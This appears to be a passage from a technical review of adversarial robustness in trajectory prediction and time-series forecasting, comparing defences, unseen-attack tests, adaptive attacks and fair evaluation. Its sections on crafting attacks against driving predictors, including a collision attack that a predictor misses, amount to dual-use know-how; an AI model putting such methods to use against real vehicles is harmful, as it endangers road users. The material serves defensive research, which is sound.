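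Strengthening a defence can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs without improving robustness. When Cao and colleagues raised the weight of the feature penalty from 0.1 to 10, the clean ADE rose from 2.29 to 2.57 metres, while the ADE under attack stayed almost the same. A developer who tuned the penalty only on attacked inputs would see little difference between the two weights.

Whether the lost accuracy on ordinary inputs is worth accepting depends partly on how common attacks are. On Argoverse 1, SSAT adds 0.32 metres to the error on ordinary scenes and reduces the error under attack by 1.66 metres, so it lowers the average error only if more than 16% of scenes are attacked. For RobustTraj on AgentFormer with a half-metre budget, the threshold is about 2%. Both thresholds are calculated as if every metre of error were equally harmful, but an attacker would choose a moment when an error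 could cause a crash, so a defence may be worthwhile even when attacks are much rarer.

### Smoothing with and without a loss

For each model, the table uses the one smoothing setting that always helped under attack in the 2026 study by Schumann and colleagues. Smoothing with these settings did not raise the clean error in three of the four cases. Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing can act as regularisation, which would explain why ADAPT became more accurate on rounD.

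Trajectron++ on rounD is the exception. Its error without a defence was only 0.116 metres, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. The best smoothed version had a clean error of 0.300 metres, and it needed training on noisy histories to reach that. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this case but still conclude that smoothing causes at most a marginal loss. The extra 18 centimetres may matter little, but the error is more than two and a half times that of the undefended model.

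The claim also depends on choosing the right noise. Position noise of 0.25 metres raised ADAPT's clean error on rounD from 0.537 to 1.504 metres. On L-GAP, position noise of 1 metre made the clean error more than five times as large.

Jiao and colleagues measured larger losses of accuracy for the older smoothing method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues. When they smoothed histories only at test time, clean ADE rose by 17% on Argoverse 1, 56% on Argoverse 2 and 16% on ApolloScape. When they smoothed during training, the rises were 5%, 5% and 19%. For AgentFormer, Cao and colleagues found a rise of about 29% with smoothing at test time and 13% with it during training.

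These losses don't contradict the 2026 results, because the methods differ. The older method smooths the only history the model receives, which can remove real detail such as the start of a sharp turn. Smoothing only at test time also gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. With randomized smoothing, much of the noise cancels in the average.

### Price models, scans and images

ANSR, which tolerates output changes no larger than the difference between neighbouring records, has no consistent effect on clean error. The large improvement on murders comes mostly from handling outliers better. Replacing the squared loss with the pseudo-Huber loss, which gives extreme errors less weight, lowered the clean error from 1,840 to 295 without ANSR. The undefended model was therefore a poor baseline, so the 86% fall isn't evidence that robustness improves accuracy.

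On CT slices, ANSR's clean error was 54% higher than with no defence, although results varied considerably between runs. Gradient regularisation raised the clean error by only 8% but protected less well. On malware risk and on compressor and turbine wear, ANSR's clean errors differed from the undefended errors by 7% to 17%, which is within the variation between runs.

A defence can look robust because it is inaccurate on all inputs, as happened with malware. Combining ANSR, the pseudo-Huber loss and gradient regularisation gave an error of 0.194 under attack and 0.181 on clean inputs. The attack added little error, but the clean error was 2.7 times the undefended model's 0.067. Gradient regularisation alone gave lower errors, 0.157 under attack and 0.072 on clean inputs. Nguyen and Raff tuned the defences for error under attack, so other settings might have reduced accuracy less.

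A consistency target can also reduce clean accuracy, even though it trains the model to keep its old output. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE with a budget of 4/255 lowered CLIP's average accuracy on 13 data sets from 73.1% to 61.1%, while TeCoA lowered it to 54.2%. FARE's loss of 12 percentage points is still large for an encoder meant to replace the old one directly.

For reconstruction methods, the effect on ordinary inputs depends on which error one measures. The smooth encoders of Cemgil and colleagues reconstructed ordinary digits slightly worse than a plain variational autoencoder, but classifiers that used their latent codes were more accurate. The Seatbelt-VAE of Willetts and colleagues, however, lost classification accuracy on CIFAR-10.

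Some forecasters improve on ordinary inputs after adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, the error on unperturbed river flow data fell from about 10.6 to 7.4, though some of the gain may come from the longer training.

### Clean accuracy and robustness across forecasters

A separate question is whether the most accurate models tend to be the least robust before anyone adds a defence. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, compared 21 forecasters on six data sets of electricity and weather measurements. Each forecaster read 336 past values and predicted the next 96, once from the original history and once from a history with a simulated fault. The faults were of four kinds:

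- a brief spike or shift, with its timing also distorted
- a shared shock to several series that breaks the usual relationships between them
- a change in trend, level and seasonal pattern, with blocks of data missing around the change
- a faulty sensor whose errors spread to other series

Zhao and colleagues ranked the forecasters by clean error and by robustness, which they measured as the median percentage increase in error. The rankings had a correlation of −0.544, so the more accurate forecasters tended to be less robust. The table gives six examples, with mean squared errors averaged over the data sets. The errors for faulty histories are also averaged over all four kinds of fault.

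| Forecaster | Clean error | Clean rank | Error with faults | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 1 | 21.6 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 2 | 162.7 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 3 | 83.2 | 21 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 12 | 0.78 | 3 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 16 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 21 | 129.5 | 4 |

The negative correlation depends on measuring robustness as a percentage of the clean error, which favours forecasters that were already inaccurate. On this measure, repeating the last value ranks fourth and iTransformer ranks last, although iTransformer's average error with faults is much lower. Ranking the 21 forecasters by average error with faults instead gives a correlation of about +0.05 with the clean ranking. Zhao and colleagues prefer the median because a few extreme cases dominate the average. They correctly point out that clean accuracy fails to predict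 robustness under either ranking, but only the percentage ranking suggests that the two conflict.

The results for each kind of fault are more informative than the overall figure. For brief shocks and broken relationships between series, the forecasters ranked nearly the same on clean and faulted data, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.95, and no forecaster's median error rose by more than 18%. For changes of pattern and spreading sensor faults, the correlations were only 0.03 and 0.06, and errors often grew more than tenfold.

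*TS-Fault* places each fault where it is likely to matter for prediction, but does not search for the change that most harms a particular forecaster, so even its small faults are not adversarial attacks. Its larger faults also go far beyond the small budgets common in adversarial training. A forecaster can withstand faults but fail under attacks, or the reverse. The internal state of a recurrent network such as GRU has a fixed range, so a huge false reading cannot push its output arbitrarily far. This could help explain why GRU's error rose so little, but it does not guarantee that GRU would withstand a small change carefully chosen by an attacker.

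The benchmark also changes the trend in the history but keeps the recorded future as the target. This is right if a sensor has failed. But if the trend had really changed, the future would probably have changed too, and a forecaster that followed the new trend would be correct. *TS-Fault* counts that forecast as an error, so it may penalise the forecasters that adapt fastest to their input.

None of the 21 forecasters had a defence against adversarial attacks, so the comparison between architectures cannot show what adversarial training does to any one of them. Even if GRU is more robust and less accurate than iTransformer, adversarial training might still make iTransformer more robust with little loss of accuracy.

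## Whether the protection holds against attacks not used in training

A real attacker can use an attack that the model was not trained on. Jiao and colleagues point out that many adversarially trained models resist only specific attacks, and claim that SSAT generalises better because it divides the latent space into a manoeuvre, a headway and a remainder. To test this, they trained separate models on each of their three attacks and tested every model on all three.

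### SSAT's errors under unfamiliar attacks

The comparison includes a version of SSAT that keeps the discriminators but has no latent labels. The table gives errors in metres on Argoverse 1. Each column shows the error that the attack is designed to raise: ADE, error to the right, or error forward along the road.

| Training attack | Method | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
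| None | LaneGCN | 5.17 | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| None | LaneGCN with SSAT's latent space | 5.16 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| ADE | Standard adversarial training | 3.76 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| ADE | SSAT without labels | 3.48 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| ADE | SSAT | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Lateral | Standard adversarial training | 4.28 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
| Lateral | SSAT without labels | 4.11 | 0.69 | 2.54 |
| Lateral | SSAT | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
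| Longitudinal | Standard adversarial training | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Longitudinal | SSAT without labels | 3.40 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Longitudinal | SSAT | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

SSAT has a lower error than standard adversarial training in all six cases where the test attack differs from the training attack. The difference ranges from 0.05 metres, for ADE attacks after longitudinal training, to 1.21 metres, for longitudinal attacks after ADE training.

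The labels contribute almost nothing to the largest of these gains. After ADE training, the architecture alone lowers the longitudinal error from 2.66 to 1.49 metres, and adding the labels lowers it only to 1.45. The labels matter more after longitudinal training, where the lateral error is 0.60 metres with standard adversarial training, 0.61 with the architecture alone and 0.52 with the labels.

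The labels reduce the error by 7% to 14% on the attack used in training, but by only 1% to 4% in five of the six unfamiliar cases. The exception is the lateral error after longitudinal training, which falls by 15%. This suggests that the labels do not help mainly with generalisation, since their effect should then be largest on unfamiliar attacks.

The choice of training attack often matters more than the choice of method. Standard adversarial training on longitudinal attacks protects better against ADE attacks (an error of 3.33 metres) than training on ADE attacks (3.76 metres). Most of the error these attacks cause may lie along the road, and an attack that always pushes the prediction forward may give a steadier training signal than one that can push it in any direction.

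SSAT also does well with longitudinal training. Its error under ADE attacks is almost the same as with ADE training, and its errors under the other two attacks are lower. The *Supplementary Material* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its clean error is also lower, at 1.65 metres instead of 1.85. A developer who used standard adversarial training could therefore gain a lot just by changing the training attack.

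### What the ablation cannot separate

Without adversarial training, adding the latent space barely changes the ADE under attack and slightly raises the other two errors, so any benefit comes from combining it with adversarial training.

The version without labels still has the ten-number latent space, the discriminators and a small three-layer decoder, which standard adversarial training lacks. Compression to ten numbers may alone explain much of the improvement. Testing a model with the same latent space but no discriminators would show whether the chosen distributions matter.

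The comparison also removes the manoeuvre and headway labels together, along with the extra weight that SSAT gives to examples with the wrong manoeuvre, so it can't show which label helps.

The versions with and without labels have identical errors before adversarial training, so they probably share a starting model. If that model had already learned from the labels, the "unlabelled" version would still benefit from them somewhat, and the ablation would understate how much the labels help.

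### How different the test attacks were

All three attacks use PGD on the same vehicle, with a stated limit of one metre. The ADE attack raises errors in every direction, so a model trained on it has already learned from some rightward and forward errors. Tests on the other two attacks therefore show whether protection carries over between similar attacks, not whether it extends to a different kind of attack.

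In the supplement, Jiao and colleagues add two attacks with a limit of 1.5 metres, and SSAT again does better than standard adversarial training. The first attack maximises the sum of the absolute errors in the two coordinates. This sum is between 1 and about 1.4 times the straight-line error, so the attack is close to the ADE attack. The second maximises the error at the last predicted position.

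These attacks may also be weaker than their budgets allow. The supplement lists a PGD budget of 0.4 for both, with 20 steps of 0.01. If an attack starts from the unaltered path, it can move a value by at most 0.2, half the budget. The longitudinal attack also cannot reach its budget of 0.3, while the lateral attack takes 40 steps and can reach its full budget.

The directional tests cover only shifts to the right and forward, and they measure signed error, so a defence could score well by biasing every prediction to the left or backwards. Testing attacks in those directions would reveal this bias. Such attacks also matter for safety, since a car that wrongly expects another to slow down may brake or swerve.

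The attacker changes only one vehicle's history, but LaneGCN also uses the movements of surrounding vehicles. Two cooperating drivers, or one driver trying to distort the prediction for a neighbouring car, could exploit this.

Jiao and colleagues do not report how much the errors vary between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.05 metres, then with five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 0.03 metres. A difference of 0.12 metres would then be convincing, but one of 0.01 metres could easily be due to chance. Several of the differences between SSAT with and without labels are 0.04 metres or less.

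### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

A low error under attack may mean only that the attack failed to find the harmful inputs. PGD relies on gradients, so a defence that makes the gradients useless can look robust when it isn't.

For example, suppose a path predictor rounds every past position to the nearest half metre. A tiny change to a position almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But if a car is 0.2 metres from the lane centre, moving it 0.1 metres farther away changes the rounded value from 0 to 0.5 metres, and PGD cannot find this change from the gradient.

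An adaptive attack takes the particular defence into account. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* lists two standard methods for such attacks. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) substitutes a smooth approximation for a step that blocks gradients, but only when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker would compute the gradient as if the positions were not rounded. EOT (expectation over transformation) averages the gradient over many random draws, which suits defences that add noise.

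The right adaptive attack depends on the defence:

- For a predictor that samples several paths, the attacker can use the mean latent code, as in the deterministic attack, or average the gradient over many fixed draws.
- For randomized smoothing, the attacker should average the gradient over noisy copies of the history, which the attacks in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* apparently did not do.
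- For SSAT, the attacker should target the latent space as well as the predicted path.

The published tests of SSAT include no attack on the latent labels. One such attack would maximise the latent-label loss to find out how easily the encoder confuses one manoeuvre with another. Another would leave the labelled numbers almost unchanged and cause the error through the other six:

max over δ in S of [ path error(x + δ) − c · ‖z_lab(x + δ) − z_lab(x)‖² ]

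Here z_lab is the labelled parts of the latent space, and c sets how strongly the attack avoids changing them. If this attack still produced large errors, correct labels would not be enough to keep the path correct.

Attacks that need no gradients, such as *DTP-Attack*, are another way to check whether the protection holds. DTP-Attack was more effective in tests on several models and data sets than earlier attacks that also lacked access to the model's internals.

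An attacker can also compute an attack on one model and use it on another. In the *STEP* tests, these transferred attacks were about as successful as direct ones against three of the four path predictors. The fourth, ADAPT, changed little in accuracy when the attack could move positions by up to half a metre, and in some cases it improved. If a transferred attack does more damage than a direct one, the direct attack probably has a problem with its gradients.

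SSAT has no obvious step that would hide gradients, and its attacker has full knowledge of the network. However, Jiao and colleagues report no gradient-free attacks, transferred attacks or longer PGD runs, any of which could have ruled out hidden gradients.

### Attacks that a car could drive

Limiting how far each position may move does not ensure that a car could follow the altered path. Argoverse records a position every 0.1 seconds. If an attack shifts three successive positions sideways by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 metres, the car would have to accelerate sideways at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration due to gravity.

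To measure how much this matters, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from L-GAP, each with a self-driving car approaching. They set a limit of 0.9 metres. Some attacks changed the turning car's recorded positions directly, while others changed its controls (acceleration and steering). The table shows the results of attacks on ADE.

| Attack | ADE (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
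|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| On positions | 4.05 | 53.4 |
| On positions, with limits on speed and acceleration | 3.07 | 49.4 |
| On controls | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| On controls, with a limit on the future path | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The third row uses the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which takes its limits from the data. It did not help much here, partly because the recordings include collisions with extreme accelerations, which make the limits too loose.

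Attacks that a car could carry out were much weaker. Errors measured with attacks on positions may therefore exaggerate the danger. They can also exaggerate the value of a defence, because protection against impossible paths does not always carry over to possible ones. In Cao and colleagues' tests, AgentFormer did slightly worse against an attack with physical limits after standard adversarial training than it did with no defence.

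The attack in the last row also restricts what the car does next. Most attacks alter only the past and compare the prediction with the recorded future, even though the car may no longer be able to follow it. For example, if a driver plans to turn left but the altered history leaves the car where it can only go straight, a correct prediction of "straight" counts as a large error. Schumann and colleagues avoid this by altering the past and future together and keeping the altered future close to the recorded path.

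### Collisions that the model misses

Schumann and colleagues also change the attacking car's future path for a different goal, in what they call a false negative collision attack. The attacking car drives into the self-driving car, while its past movements keep the prediction close to what it would have been without an attack. In at least 70% of cases, the altered path led to a collision that the model did not predict, even though the model made its prediction only 1.2 seconds before a possible impact.

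With attacks on the controls, the largest change to the past path averaged 5 to 7 centimetres. The ADE was between 0.11 and 0.12 metres, about the same as without an attack, so measuring only ADE against the recorded path would not have revealed a problem.

This attack shows a limit of both adversarial training and the tests. The past path hardly changes, so much of the danger comes from what the driver does after the prediction. These attacks limited the controls but not how far the altered future path could be from the recorded one. Changing the acceleration by the allowed 2 metres per second squared can put a car about 1.4 metres from its recorded position after 1.2 seconds, which may be enough to turn a near miss into a crash.

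No predictor can distinguish a driver who intends to crash from one who doesn't if their histories are nearly identical. Training on the altered history with the recorded future as the target would teach the model to predict the safe path again. It would be better to predict a wider range of futures, or to have the planner keep more distance. Schumann and colleagues tested only one model, on data from one simulator and without a defence, so it is unclear how well any of the methods described earlier would work here.

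### Attacks on a live forecast

An attacker who alters a live data stream must also choose when to act. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that forecasts household electricity use one minute ahead. The attacker knows the forecaster but can store only recent data, and alters about 10% of the time steps.

Prediction intervals determine when the attack starts. One part of the system estimates a low and a high value for the next reading, then widens this interval by an amount chosen on separate data so that it contains the true value as often as intended. When the interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones, the attack alters the input using FGSM or a similar method that takes repeated steps.

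Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues compared selective timing with an attack that ignores the intervals but alters a similar share of the data. On one household's data, with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a repeated-step attack produced an error of 0.280 with selective timing and 0.129 without it. Selective timing raised the error by a factor of up to 2.17 on that household's data and up to 2.42 on data from 25 houses in Texas. It also made the attacks harder to detect.

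These factors do not compare attacked forecasts with unattacked ones, because the study measures errors only at the attacked time steps and gives no error for the same steps without an attack. Many of the attacks fell during peaks in demand, when the forecast may have been poor anyway. The study also describes a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, when it normally means that the forecaster is uncertain.

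The effect of the budget supports this doubt. For FGSM on the single household, tripling the budget raised the error by only 17% with selective timing, from 0.253 to 0.297, but doubled it without selective timing, from 0.117 to 0.237. Much of the selective attack's error may therefore have come from the chosen minutes being harder to predict.

Tests should still vary when attacks occur, because an error during a peak can cost a grid operator more than the same error at night. If peaks make up 5% of the day and training spreads its attacks evenly, only 5% of the training attacks will fall in a peak, while a real attacker might attack only during peaks. INTARG did not test an adversarially trained forecaster.

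### How far each attack moves the output

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, offer a way to relate a familiar attack to an unfamiliar one. They study image classifiers and measure how far each attack moves the logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If C₁ and C₂ are the sets of inputs that two attacks can reach from an image x, the difference between the losses under the two attacks is, with high probability, at most

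M · average over x of [ max over x′ in C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over x′ in C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ] + D

Here h gives the logits, M bounds how quickly the loss changes with them, and D accounts for measuring the average on a finite sample. The theorem assumes the loss is bounded above.

Dai and colleagues penalised the largest change in the logits during adversarial training, which added a consistency target to the usual class labels. They trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited in Euclidean size and tested on StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing each pixel separately. The penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.17% to 89.43%.

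The protection did not extend to every attack. In a separate experiment with a weaker penalty and 12 kinds of attack, the share of images the model classified correctly under all 12 rose only from 0.10% to 5.94%.

The penalty also helped preserve protection against the original attack when the model was later trained on a new one. Further training on StAdv alone lowered accuracy under the original attack from 69.7% to 45.45% without the penalty, but only from 69.84% to 62.22% with it. A developer who updates a path predictor after each newly discovered attack might lose earlier protection in the same way.

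For a path predictor, the predicted positions would replace the logits. ADE can't change by more than the average distance they move, so M is 1 and the bound is in metres. If one attack moves the predicted positions by at most 0.4 metres on average and another by at most 1 metre, the errors under the two attacks differ by at most 1.4 metres, apart from the sampling allowance. Squared error has no fixed M unless the errors are bounded.

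The bound includes how far an unfamiliar attack moves the output, which training on another attack may not reduce, so it does not guarantee protection against unfamiliar attacks. It still suggests that it is useful to measure how far each attack moves a model's prediction from its undisturbed prediction, which can be done without a record of what actually happened next.

The same measurement in SSAT's latent space would test its main argument directly. If the parts separate different kinds of attack, a longitudinal attack should change the headway but leave the manoeuvre almost unchanged. If both change, or if most of the change is in the remaining six numbers, the separation has failed even if the final error is low.

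### What a fair test would include

A fair comparison of defences requires common attack limits. Studies of vehicle paths often set the limit at one metre, but they do not always apply it in the same way. Cao and colleagues allow a metre in each coordinate, which permits a diagonal shift of 1.4 metres, while other attacks also limit speed or steering. A common test would apply several distance limits, each with and without physical limits on the car's motion, and give every attack enough steps to reach the distance limit.

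The attack goals should include errors in all four directions, as well as false collisions, missed collisions and confusion about the manoeuvre. Developers should not use the attacks reserved for the final test to choose settings such as the weight of the latent-label loss, because those attacks would then no longer be unfamiliar.

Averaging the errors for each attack separately also understates the error an attacker can cause by choosing between attacks. Suppose a sideways attack causes errors of 1 and 4 metres in two scenes, while a forward attack causes errors of 4 and 1 metres. Each attack averages 2.5 metres, but an attacker who picks the more damaging one for each scene averages 4 metres. The test should therefore report the worst result for each scene as well as the average for each attack.

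Every defence also needs to be tested against an adaptive attack on the whole system. Jiao and colleagues suggest that a car could reconstruct each history it observes and switch to a robust predictor only when a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. This could preserve accuracy in ordinary traffic, but an attacker would try to keep the error just below the threshold for switching, which tests of the robust predictor alone would miss.

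Every result should be reported with the model's error on unaltered inputs, although that error alone is weak evidence of robustness. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared three kinds of path model on recorded traffic at intersections, using the same inputs and measures for each. All three had average and final errors below 0.08 on unaltered inputs, but they differed in sensitivity to attacks. Repeated training runs would show which of these differences are larger than chance variation.

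The last measurement is the harm that wrong predictions cause. A larger version of Cao and colleagues' planner test would let the other vehicles react. It would also count unnecessary emergency braking as well as collisions, since a planner that stops for every doubtful prediction could avoid hitting vehicles ahead but cause collisions behind it.
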